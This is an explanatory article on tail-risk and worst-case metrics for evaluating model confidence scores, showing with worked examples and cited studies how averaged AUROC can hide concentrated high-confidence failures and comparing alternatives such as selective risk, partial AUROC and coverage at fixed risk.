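# Tail-Risk and Worst-Case Metrics for Evaluating Model Confidence

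## Confidence scores and what AUROC measures

Tail-risk and worst-case metrics for model confidence measure how badly a confidence score can fail, and where, rather than how well it performs overall. A confidence score is a number meant to be higher when a model's answer is more likely to be right. People use these scores to decide which answers to accept and which to withhold or pass to a human. Confidence scores are usually evaluated by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Because AUROC is an average, it can hide the failures that tail-risk and worst-case metrics are designed to measure.

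The setting is simple. A model (in recent work mostly a large language model, which writes text one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time) answers a set of questions. A grader marks each answer right or wrong, and some method gives each answer a score. Four kinds of score are common:

- Token probability: the probability the model gave to the tokens of its own answer, multiplied together or averaged.
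- Stated confidence: a number, often from 0 to 100, that the prompt asks the model to write beside its answer.
- Agreement between samples, also called self-consistency: the share of repeated runs on the same question that end in the most common answer.
- A probe: a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether the answer is right.

AUROC takes the correctness marks as given, so errors in them directly affect the result. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that 61 marked answers with software, often another language model. Only 14 of those 61 checked the software against human judgement. Ilia and Aziz also compared seven confidence scores on trivia questions, using human marks as the reference. When a poor automated grader marked the answers instead, the score that ranked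 first under human marks often dropped to between fourth and sixth.

### The ROC curve and the pairwise formula

Suppose a user accepts every answer whose score reaches some threshold and rejects the rest. With right answers as the positive class, the true positive rate is the fraction of right answers the user accepts, and the false positive rate is the fraction of wrong answers the user accepts. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold drops from above the highest score to the lowest.

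Some papers treat wrong answers as the positives and rank by uncertainty instead of confidence. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026), a benchmark on automatic marking of student work, does this. AUROC stays the same because reversing both the labels and the order of the scores preserves every comparison. But a "false positive" is now a right answer flagged as doubtful, which is usually the less serious mistake.

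The area under the curve has a second reading that needs no curve at all: it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as one half. Write R for the set of right answers, W for the set of wrong ones, n for the size of each set and s for the score:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_R\,n_W}\sum_{i\in R}\sum_{j\in W}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[s_i=s_j]\right)$$

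The bold 1 equals one when the condition in its brackets holds and zero otherwise. With eight answers, five right and three wrong, the sum is small enough to do by hand.

| Threshold | Answers at this score | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | one right | 1/5 | 0/3 |
| 0.90 | one wrong | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| 0.85 | one right | 2/5 | 1/3 |
| 0.80 | one right | 3/5 | 1/3 |
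| 0.70 | one right | 4/5 | 1/3 |
| 0.60 | one right, one wrong | 5/5 | 2/3 |
| 0.30 | one wrong | 5/5 | 3/3 |

There are 5 × 3 = 15 pairs of right and wrong answers. Only one right answer scores above the wrong answer at 0.90, which gives 1 point. Four right answers score above the wrong answer at 0.60 and one ties with it, which gives 4.5. All five score above the wrong answer at 0.30, which gives 5. The total is 10.5, and 10.5/15 = 0.70. The area under the plotted curve is also 0.70, the total area of three strips that are each one third wide and have average heights of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0.

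The half point for ties can change AUROC substantially. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) gives the formula with only the strict inequality, which would yield 10/15, or 0.67, on these eight answers. If every answer has the same score, the strict version gives 0 instead of the correct 0.5. Ties are common with agreement scores. With two samples per question, agreement can only be one half or one, so a large share of all pairs must tie.

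Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and an AUROC of 1.0 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. Many papers multiply AUROC by 100, writing 70 for 0.70.

### Discrimination and calibration

AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its numerical scale. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence, and a score can have either property without the other.

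If a model states 0.99 confidence for each of five right answers and 0.98 for each of five wrong ones, its AUROC is exactly 1, because the right answer has the higher confidence in all 25 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. But anyone who takes 0.98 at face value would expect only 2% of answers with that score to be wrong, and here all five are.

The usual measure of that mismatch is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the N answers into M bins by confidence and takes, in each bin, the gap between the accuracy and the mean confidence. It then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

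$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

With ten equal-width bins, all ten answers in the example fall into the top bin. Accuracy there is 0.5 and mean confidence is 0.985, so ECE is 0.485. Conversely, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that a constant score equal to the model's overall accuracy has an ECE of zero but does not rank the answers. They also complain that papers often report ranking results as calibration.

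Real scores come close to the first of these extremes. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) tested several scores on nine open models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the probability of the whole response had an AUROC of 79.0% and an ECE of 50.0%. Self-consistency over five samples had almost the same AUROC, 79.5%, but an ECE of 15.8%.

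The 50.0 comes mostly from how the score is calculated. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so for a long chain of reasoning it is near zero whether the answer is right or wrong. Li and colleagues balanced the test so that half the answers were right, which puts a confidence near zero about 50 percentage points below the accuracy. The score still ranked answers well because wrong answers tended to be longer, and longer responses have lower probability. On BBH, a mixed set of reasoning tasks where right and wrong responses were closer in length, the same score reached only 63.6.

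It is less clear whether improving one property worsens the other. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, built a benchmark from 347,496 reasoning traces by six models and report a persistent trade-off between AUROC and ECE. In early trials, tuning for AUROC alone often ruined calibration, so they tuned on a blend of the two. But the trade-off is hard to see among their best-scoring methods. The method with the best AUROC scored 0.672 with an ECE of 0.160, and a close variant scored 0.670 with the best ECE, 0.148. The 0.002 gap in AUROC is meaningless because the reported spreads for those values are 0.03 to 0.04. Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between AUROC and ECE across models (−0.147 on average) for their own method. It is safer to conclude that the two are separate properties and that a good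 value of one is weak evidence of a good value of the other.

### Coverage and selective risk

Someone who has to act on a model's answers cares about two quantities that neither AUROC nor ECE gives directly. Coverage is the fraction of answers with confidence above a chosen threshold, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold varies. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) treats this curve as the entire performance profile of a classifier that may decline to answer. Two common summaries of the curve are the area under it (AURC) and the selective risk at a fixed coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports selective risk at coverages of 0.8 and 0.9 on scientific questions.

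On the eight answers in the table, accepting only the most confident one gives a coverage of 1/8 and a risk of zero. Accepting two gives a risk of 1/2, since the second answer is wrong. The next three answers are right, so risk falls to 1/3, 1/4 and then 1/5 as they are added. The two answers at 0.60 enter together, so no threshold gives a coverage of 6/8. Risk rises to 2/7 at a coverage of 7/8 and to 3/8, the overall error rate, when the user accepts everything. Risk need not rise smoothly with coverage, especially on small samples.

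The two curves carry the same decisions in different units. If *a* is the model's accuracy, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

$$\text{coverage}=a\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-a)\cdot\mathrm{FPR},\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{(1-a)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}}{\text{coverage}}$$

Accuracy appears in both formulas and in neither axis of the ROC curve.

### Why AUROC became the usual choice

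One advantage of AUROC is that it doesn't depend on a model's accuracy, so researchers can use it to compare confidence scores between models that differ in accuracy. But this also means AUROC doesn't reflect differences in risk. A model that gets 90% of questions right and one that gets 50% right have very different risk-coverage curves, even when their scores separate right answers from wrong ones equally well. If a threshold accepts 80% of each model's right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, both models have the same point on the ROC curve, but the selective risk is 1.4% for the more accurate model and 11.1% for the other.

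AUROC also doesn't require choosing a threshold, because it averages over all of them. This is useful because people who develop a scoring method seldom know where later users will set the threshold between accepting and rejecting, and a hospital and a search engine are unlikely to set it in the same place.

Scale is probably the most important consideration for language models. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for choosing it in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. Stated confidence is often on the wrong scale, and agreement over a few samples can take only a few values, but either can still rank answers well. Some scores are not on a probability scale at all. Entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's predictions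 are, has no upper limit when summed over a long response, so Li and colleagues could report its AUROC but not its ECE.

Such a score can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) does using the lowest and highest observed values as endpoints. A single extreme value can then shift the confidence of every other answer, which can change the ECE but not the AUROC.

AUROC was the most common measure in the 67 papers that Ilia and Aziz reviewed. It appeared in 40 of them (59.7%), while ECE, the next most common, appeared in 26 (38.8%). Liang and colleagues surveyed 159 papers, of which 146 tested their scores against correctness. Of those 146, 81 reported only ranking metrics, which include AUROC and related measures such as the area under the risk-coverage curve. More than half of the 146 papers therefore didn't report whether answers given a confidence of 0.9 are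 correct about 90% of the time.

### Averages of averages

A single AUROC is already an average over every pair of right and wrong answers in a test set. The figure in an abstract or headline table is often averaged several more times. Li and colleagues average theirs over nine models and five random seeds. Del and colleagues compute AUROC on each task for repeated random draws from a pool of ten samples per question, then average over the tasks, three models and the draws. Their figure for single-sample stated confidence in the humanities, 68.5, is the mean of six task scores that range from 57.4 in law to 79.2 in business.

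Pooling all the answers into one curve can't replace averaging, because it measures something different. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) does both for its risk-coverage curves, using five splits of the data. Each split has its own correction to the confidence scale, so pooling compares confidence scores that are on different scales, and the pooled area can differ appreciably from the mean of the five separate areas.

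Khanmohammadi and colleagues average AUROC without weights, first over six test datasets for each model and then over six models. Their best AUROC of 0.672 is therefore the mean of 36 values, and a set of 1,138 financial questions has the same weight in it as a set of 21,167 legal ones.

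## How a good average can hide a concentrated failure

Suppose two scoring methods rank the same 1,000 answers, 900 right and 100 wrong, from most to least confident. Ranking A has 5 wrong answers first, then the 900 right ones, then the other 95 wrong ones. Ranking B has 855 right answers first, then the 100 wrong ones, then the other 45 right ones.

Pairing each of the 900 right answers with each of the 100 wrong ones gives 90,000 pairs. In ranking A, each right answer outranks 95 wrong ones, which makes 85,500 correctly ordered pairs. In ranking B, 855 right answers outrank all 100 wrong ones, which also makes 85,500. Both rankings therefore have an AUROC of 85,500 / 90,000 = 0.95.

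But half of A's ten most confident answers are wrong, and none of B's are. At 90% coverage, A does better. Its 900 accepted answers include 5 errors (0.6%), while B's include 45 (5%). A overtakes B after 860 accepted answers, when each has five errors. B is therefore better for someone who acts only on the most confident answers, and A is better for someone who wants to automate 90% of all answers.

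A published AUROC usually averages over pairs of answers (and therefore over thresholds), groups of questions pooled into one test set, datasets and repeated runs, and errors of unequal severity. Each of these four averages can hide a different kind of failure.

### Pairs and thresholds

For each wrong answer *j*, let *d* be the fraction of right answers that have lower confidence than it, with ties counted as half. AUROC is one minus the mean of these fractions:

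$$\mathrm{AUROC}=1-\frac{1}{n_W}\sum_{j\in W}d_j$$

In A, five wrong answers have *d* = 1 and the other 95 have *d* = 0, while in B all 100 have *d* = 0.05, so the mean is 0.05 in both. Because the formula averages over all the wrong answers, a single one, however confident, can lower AUROC by at most 1/100 here. In a test set with 2,000 wrong answers, five of them could outrank every right answer and together lower AUROC by only 0.0025.

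The ROC curves of A and B have the same area under them but cross at a false positive rate of 0.05. If one curve lay above the other everywhere, the method with the higher AUROC would be the better one. Hand (2009) argues in *Measuring classifier performance* that crossing is likely in practice because researchers mostly compare methods that perform about equally well. He cites an earlier comparison of classifiers on ten datasets, in which one classifier was best at every threshold on only one dataset.

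The shape of the curve can matter a great deal to a user. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a simulated model with a 25% error rate and a confidence score whose AUROC is 0.71. Cutting the error rate to 5% means discarding 52% of the valid answers. That figure depends on the simulated scores as well as on the AUROC. If the score ranked 71% of the right answers above all the wrong ones and the rest below them, as in B, the AUROC would still be 0.71, but the user would discard only 29% of the valid answers. If it instead ranked 29% of the wrong answers above all the right ones, as in A, no threshold would bring the error rate below 8.8%.

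### Groups pooled together

Most test sets mix subjects, sources or levels of difficulty. Let *p* be the share of all right answers that belong to a group and *q* the share of all wrong answers that do. Let *A* with subscripts *g* and *h* be the probability that a random right answer from group *g* has a higher score than a random wrong answer from group *h*. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\sum_{g}\sum_{h}p_g\,q_h\,A_{gh}$$

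*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on clinical prediction, gives this formula for two groups. *Attributing AUC-ROC to Analyze Binary Classifier Performance* (2022) plots the values of *A* as a grid, with loan grades as the groups. The diagonal holds each group's own AUROC, and every other cell compares right answers in one group with wrong answers in another.

For a group with 2% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones, the weights are:

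| | Wrong answers in the group (5%) | Wrong answers elsewhere (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in the group (2%) | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| Right answers elsewhere (98%) | 0.049 | 0.931 |

Among the 1,000 answers above, such a group would have 18 right answers and 5 wrong ones, which form 90 of the 90,000 pairs. If its answers are next to each other in the ranking, changing their order from perfect to completely backwards lowers the pooled AUROC by 0.001. Rounding to two decimals would usually hide the change.

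Ranking A could contain exactly this group. If the five wrong answers at the top of A all belong to the group, the group's own AUROC is zero, because each of those errors ranks above all 18 of the group's right answers. A's overall AUROC is 0.05 short of 1. Comparisons between the five errors and right answers outside the group account for 0.049 of that shortfall, and comparisons within the group account for 0.001. A reader who sees only the overall AUROC of 0.95 can't tell whether the five errors are scattered or all fall within the same group of 23 answers.

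The cross-group terms can also raise the pooled figure when the score is uninformative within every group. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the easy question are right, and all ten have a score of one. Only one response to the hard question is right, and all ten have a score of zero. Every comparison within a question is a tie, so the AUROC for each question is 0.5 and the score can't help anyone choose between two responses to it. The pooled AUROC is still 0.9 because the score separates the easy question from the hard one. The comparison of right answers to the easy question with wrong answers to the hard one contributes 0.81, and the two within-question terms contribute 0.045 each.

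Zhou and colleagues found a milder version of this in real models. They tested five models with four scores based on token probabilities, using competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. For every model, each score was better at identifying which questions the model tended to get right than at separating right from wrong responses to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four scores were close to chance at ranking responses to the same question.

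Many evaluations can't detect this because they collect only one answer per question, so every pair of answers that AUROC compares comes from two different questions. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) concludes that, in this design, question difficulty alone could produce any pooled AUROC, however high. The paper recommends checking whether a confidence score improves on a predictor that uses only the question.

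*Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) points out that cross-group terms can also lower the pooled figure. Take two groups of equal size and accuracy, each ranked perfectly, where every score in one group is higher than every score in the other. Each group's AUROC is 1, but the pooled AUROC is 0.75 because right answers in the low-scoring group score below wrong answers in the high-scoring one.

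Published scores for individual groups can differ widely from the pooled score. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) compares 33 language models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. One model has an overall AUROC of 0.712, but 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485 on natural science, where its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Someone who chose that model for chemistry because of its 0.712 would have no working confidence score.

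### Agents: which task, or which attempt?

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) measured pooled, between-task and within-task AUROC on the same agents. Each agent is a language model that carries out household tasks step by step in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. At every step, it states how confident it is that the current attempt will eventually succeed.

Hathidara calculated the pooled AUROC by comparing steps from successful attempts with steps from failed ones, regardless of task. He calculated the between-task AUROC the same way, but replaced each step's confidence with the mean confidence for its task, so only differences between tasks remained. For the within-task AUROC, he compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, then averaged over the tasks that had both outcomes. The table gives results over the first three steps for agents with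 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, before any training in confidence, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| AUROC | 7B agent | 14B agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.689 [0.640, 0.733] | 0.722 [0.667, 0.774] |
| Between tasks | 0.825 [0.758, 0.881] | 0.830 [0.748, 0.896] |
| Within a task | 0.606 [0.515, 0.696] | 0.456 [0.395, 0.519] |

Although the larger agent has the higher pooled figure, with overlapping intervals, its confidence doesn't separate good attempts from bad ones at the same task. A controller could still use that confidence to decide which tasks to pass to a human, but not to decide whether to abandon an attempt and start again. The within-task figures come from only 20 of the 128 tasks for the 7B agent and 22 for the 14B agent, because each agent always succeeded or always failed at the rest.

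Hathidara then trained the 7B agent with rewards for confidence that matched the outcome. The best of four reward designs raised the pooled AUROC from 0.689 to 0.790 and the between-task AUROC from 0.825 to 0.897. The within-task AUROC was also higher after training, at 0.661 compared with 0.606, but the two figures cover different sets of tasks, because the agent had both successes and failures on different tasks after training. On the seven tasks that had both outcomes before and after training, the within-task AUROC fell by 0.092, with an interval for the change from −0.262 to 0.062. The agent therefore got better at recognising which tasks it would fail. There is no sign that it got better at judging its attempts within a task, although seven tasks are too few to rule out a small gain.

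A step's position in the episode can also inflate the pooled AUROC. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so late steps mostly belong to failures. Over all steps, the untrained 7B agent's confidence had a pooled AUROC of 0.740, while ranking steps by how early they came, without using confidence, gave 0.817. Over the first three steps, ranking by position gave 0.499, which is about chance.

### One threshold for every group

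Reporting AUROC separately for each group removes the cross-group terms but can still hide the failure. A group's AUROC depends only on how scores are ordered within it, while users normally apply one threshold to everyone. Suppose a diagnostic model gives two sick patients probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and two healthy patients 0.4 and 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, it finds both sick patients. If the probabilities in another group are half as large, the order is the same and the AUROC is still 1, but the model misses both sick patients at that threshold.

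In *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in chest X-rays. They used AUROC to measure how well a model ranks images with a disease above images without it, so it evaluates the diagnosis rather than a separate confidence score. They rotated each image by 15 and 30 degrees in both directions and measured how much an image model's internal representation of it changed. They set quartile boundaries for this change on one set of patients and used them to sort 42,918 test images into four groups, from most to least stable. They then tested three models on four conditions.

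In the least stable group, recall (the share of diseased images the model flags, here at a threshold of 0.5) was 0.25 to 0.30 lower than in the more stable groups, though the abstract gives the gap as 0.2 to 0.3. AUROC, however, was higher in the least stable group. For cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, the three models had AUROCs of 0.680, 0.735 and 0.650 in the most stable group and 0.813, 0.851 and 0.797 in the least stable. Disease was rarer among the unstable images, but the gap in recall remained after Shu and colleagues resampled the groups to equal prevalence.

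For the model with the best cardiomegaly AUROC, mean confidence on healthy images rose from 0.688 in the most stable group to 0.839 in the least stable, while mean confidence on diseased images barely changed (0.710 and 0.713). The study defines confidence as the larger of the probability of disease and the probability of no disease, so a model that gives a diseased image a 0.2 chance of disease is 0.8 confident. The most likely explanation is that the model assigned lower disease probabilities across the whole unstable group, which preserved the ranking but put many diseased images below 0.5.

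Shu and colleagues call these cases overconfident failures, but their figures don't establish that, because they average confidence over all diseased images, whether the model missed or caught the disease. Patients in the least stable group were also about eleven years younger on average than those in the most stable group, so high confidence on healthy images may have been partly justified. The fall in recall doesn't depend on whether the models were overconfident. Comparing the groups by AUROC alone would have suggested that the models worked best in the group where they missed the most disease.

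### Datasets and runs

Averaging one AUROC per dataset gives a small dataset more influence than pooling does, but good results on other datasets can still hide a failure. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* cites a mean AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, for a score that measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies. The mean would be 0.79 if every combination had an AUROC of 0.79, but also if 25 had 0.85 and five had 0.49, just below chance. To distinguish these cases, a reader needs all 30 values, or at least the lowest, which worst-group metrics report.

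Repeating an experiment doesn't reveal a concentrated failure if every repeat has the same imbalance in its test data. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) trained a probe to score a language model's answers. They refitted it 100 times with different random seeds, and the pooled AUROC stayed between 0.87 and 0.88. But as they report, 98.5% of the 10,705 test answers came from SQuAD, where the answer to each question is in a passage given to the model. On the other 164, from TruthfulQA, where the model must avoid common misconceptions without a passage, the AUROC was 0.62, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.70. If TruthfulQA supplied 1.5% of the right answers and 1.5% of the wrong ones, comparisons between two TruthfulQA answers would have a weight of about 0.0002 in the pooled AUROC.

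An average over training runs can also hide a weak run. In one of Hathidara's experiments, on a simulated shopping site, the same training method gave an AUROC of 0.801 with one random seed and 0.876 with another. Someone who deploys a single trained agent may get the weaker one.

### Unequal errors and Hand's objection

AUROC counts all wrong answers alike. Suppose the five errors at the top of ranking A are misspelled names and one of the 95 at the bottom is a dangerous drug dose. If the drug dose swaps places with a misspelled name, the AUROC is still exactly 0.95, but the most harmful answer in the set is now among the five most confident.

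Hand's objection to AUROC applies even when every wrong answer is equally harmful. It concerns the balance between accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. In terms of confidence scores, his argument has five premises:

1. Accepting a wrong answer has one cost, rejecting a right answer has another, and correct decisions cost nothing. Let *c* be the cost of accepting a wrong answer divided by the sum of the two costs.
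2. For each value of *c*, the threshold with the lowest total cost is the score at which the probability that an answer is right equals *c*.
3. Someone who doesn't yet know *c* can average the lowest cost over its possible values, with weights for how likely or important each value is. The weights describe the problem, so they should be the same for every scoring method.
4. AUROC is equivalent to such an average. If each threshold has a weight equal to how often the method gives that score, and the model's accuracy is *a*, the average cost is 2*a*(1 − *a*)(1 − AUROC).
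5. Different methods produce different distributions of scores, so they imply different weights on *c*.

Comparing two methods by AUROC means judging them under different assumptions about how serious false positives are relative to false negatives. Hand likens this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing the numbers.

To illustrate the fifth premise, suppose a model is right 70% of the time and has two calibrated confidence scores. If the first score gives nearly every answer about 0.7, nearly all the weight falls on the assumption that accepting a wrong answer is 2.3 times as bad as rejecting a right one. If the second gives half the answers about 0.5 and the other half about 0.9, half the weight falls on the assumption that the two errors are equally bad, and half on the assumption that accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad.

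The derivation also assumes that the probability of being right rises steadily with the score. Ranking A violates this assumption because its top five answers are wrong. For such rankings, Hand uses the convex hull of the ROC curve, which replaces dents in the curve with straight lines.

Hand's alternative, the H measure, still averages over misclassification costs but fixes the weights in advance. The default weighting is symmetric and peaks at equal costs, a choice he admits is arbitrary. It may suit confidence scores poorly, since accepting a wrong answer is often much worse than sending a right one for review. Hand recommends using weights that fit the problem when they are known, and reporting the default figure as well.

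In their reply, *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) point out that the objection applies only to AUROC as a summary of how well decisions turn out, because AUROC as a probability about pairs involves no costs. They also reject the third premise's use of the lowest cost, because it assumes that users always choose the best threshold for their costs. Many users don't know how to find that threshold, and the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next.

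In its place they suppose that every value of *c* is equally likely and that the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen answer. The expected cost, in units where the two costs add up to 2, is then

$$2a(1-a)(1-\mathrm{AUROC})+\frac{a^2+(1-a)^2}{2}$$

The weights on *c* are now the same for every method, and a higher AUROC always means a lower expected cost. This answers the charge of incoherence, but most of the cost comes from setting the threshold at random, regardless of the stakes. For rankings A and B the formula gives 0.009 + 0.41 = 0.419, compared with 0.41 for a perfect ranking and 0.50 for a random one. A hospital that chose its threshold carefully would learn little from such an average.

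*A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) states that the objection holds when each decision depends only on an item's own score and the threshold. A team that has time to review exactly 100 answers a day and picks the least confident 100 doesn't meet that condition, because whether it reviews an answer also depends on the other answers' scores. Hand assumes that cost depends only on the type of error, as do Flach and colleagues, so neither the H measure nor the reply would account for the drug dose and the misspelled name changing places.

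### The case for AUROC

AUROC uses every answer in the test set, so it varies less from sample to sample than a metric computed only from the top of the ranking. One more error among A's ten most confident answers raises their error rate by ten percentage points, while moving one wrong answer to any other position in the ranking changes AUROC by at most 0.01.

Hathidara's results show how much less precise a tail estimate can be on real data. For the untrained 7B agent, the 95% interval for pooled AUROC over the first three steps ran from 0.640 to 0.733. Among the 10% of those steps with the highest confidence, 49.3% belonged to successful attempts, with an interval from 32.3% to 67.5%, nearly four times as wide. With one of the four training rewards, AUROC rose by 0.072 and its interval excluded zero, while the success rate in the top 10% rose by 8 percentage points and its interval just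 touched zero. Someone who saw only the top-10% result might have concluded that the training had not worked. With two of the other rewards, both gains were clear. With the fourth, the gain in the top 10% was clear, but the interval for the AUROC gain only just excluded zero.

A narrow interval is useful only if the average is what we want to measure. With ten times as many answers in the same proportions, A and B would both still have an AUROC of 0.95, only with narrower intervals. But AUROC also has the advantage, which Hand acknowledges, that researchers with the same data get the same number without having to choose anything. B does better on the ten most confident answers and A does better at 90% coverage, so anyone who can choose the cut-off after seeing the results could make either method win.

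## Measuring errors at the high-confidence end

Someone who acts only on a model's most confident answers needs to know how often those answers are wrong. The simplest way to find out is to fix a cut-off before seeing the results. Five measures do this:

- True positive rate at a fixed false positive rate: the share of right answers a user can accept while accepting no more than, say, 1% of the wrong ones.
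- Partial AUROC: the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false positive rate. Dividing it by that rate gives a perfect ranking a value of 1.
- Selective risk at fixed coverage: the error rate among the most confident 10% of answers, or any other fraction.
- Coverage at fixed risk: the largest fraction of answers a user can accept with an error rate no higher than a stated limit.
- Share of high-confidence errors: the fraction of all wrong answers that lie above a stated threshold.

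The table applies them to two rankings that both have an AUROC of 0.95. Ranking A has 5 wrong answers, then 900 right, then 95 wrong. Ranking B has 855 right answers, then 100 wrong, then 45 right.

| Measure | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | 0% | 95% |
| True positive rate at a 5% false positive rate | 100% | 95% |
| Partial AUROC up to a 5% false positive rate | 0 | 0.95 |
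| Partial AUROC up to a 10% false positive rate | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Selective risk at 10% coverage | 5% | 0% |
| Selective risk at 90% coverage | 0.6% | 5% |
| Coverage at a risk of at most 0.5% | 0% | 85.9% |
| Coverage at a risk of at most 1% | 90.9% | 86.3% |
| Share of errors in the most confident 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Share of errors in the most confident 90% | 5% | 45% |

A false positive rate of 1% allows one wrong answer. In A, five wrong answers rank above the first right one, so the user can't accept any right answers at this limit. In B, the user can accept 855 right answers before reaching a wrong one. A limit of 5% allows five wrong answers, so the user can accept every right answer in A along with its five confident errors. Which ranking is better depends on the limit, so the limit should be based on the intended use.

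Partial AUROC averages the true positive rate over false positive rates from zero to a chosen limit. *LeakBoost* (2026), a paper on privacy attacks, reports it alongside the true positive rate at a single point and argues that partial AUROC is more stable. But the average includes the start of the curve, even if no one will operate there. At a false positive rate of 10%, A has the higher true positive rate (100% against 95%), while B has the higher partial AUROC. Someone who will operate at exactly 10% should compare the true positive rates at that point. A random ranking has an average partial AUROC of half the limit, or 0.025 for a limit of 5%, rather than the 0.5 that indicates chance for full AUROC.

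Unlike AUROC, fixed-rate figures also depend on which class counts as positive. If wrong answers are the positives, a low false positive rate means flagging few right answers, and the measure covers the least confident answers instead of the most confident. At a 1% false positive rate, flagging the least confident answers first catches 95% of the errors in A and none in B, which reverses the first row of the table.

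### What coverage at fixed risk leaves out

Coverage at fixed risk can miss the errors that a user is worried about. At a risk limit of 1%, a user of A can accept 909 answers: the five confident errors, all 900 right answers and four more errors. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, give the maximum coverage for any ranking as *a*/(1 − *r*), where *a* is the model's accuracy and *r* is the risk limit. Here that is 0.9/0.99, or 90.9%. A reaches this maximum because the metric counts the errors among accepted answers and ignores their order. At a limit of 0.5%, A's coverage drops to zero, because its selective risk never falls below 5/905, or 0.55%.

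The ceiling is useful when models differ in accuracy. Seifi and colleagues tested twelve models that answer questions about images and measured coverage at a risk of 20%. Averaged over scoring methods, AUROC varied little between models (0.67 to 0.75), but coverage ranged from 0.20 to 0.61, largely because accuracy ranged from 48% to 71%. The best scoring method reached a coverage of 0.51 on short answers, against a ceiling of 0.78, and 0.36 on long answers, against a ceiling of 0.70.

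Two methods with equal AUROC can also differ in coverage. Asking the models for a numerical confidence and letting them answer "unknown" both gave an average AUROC of 0.60, but coverage was 0.28 with numerical confidence and 0.17 with the "unknown" option. This gap is well above the variation between random seeds. An "unknown" option only divides answers into two groups, so a user has almost no choice of threshold.

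The share of errors that are made with high confidence is the false positive rate at the chosen threshold, with right answers as positives. It is easy to confuse with selective risk, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The five errors among A's ten most confident answers are 5% of all errors (the false positive rate), 50% of the accepted answers (the selective risk) and 0.5% of all answers. A report that gives one of these percentages should state the denominator.

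### The precedent from privacy research

In a membership-inference attack, someone with access to a trained model tries to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. The attack scores each record and guesses that those above a threshold were in the training data. Privacy researchers used to judge these attacks by average measures, either AUROC or accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued for reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. They also called for plotting the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which make performance at low false positive rates visible.

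"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two imaginary attacks. The first is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about everyone else, while the second is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy. AUROC would also be a poor measure of that threat. If an attack ranks 0.1% of members above every non-member and orders the rest at random, the pairwise formula gives an AUROC of 0.5005, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

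A real attack had the opposite problem. It labels an image as training data if the model's loss on it, a measure of prediction error, is low. Against an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, its accuracy was 60% overall but only 48% among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it was most confident of membership. It was always right about the 1% with the highest loss, so it was good at identifying non-members, but it found no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

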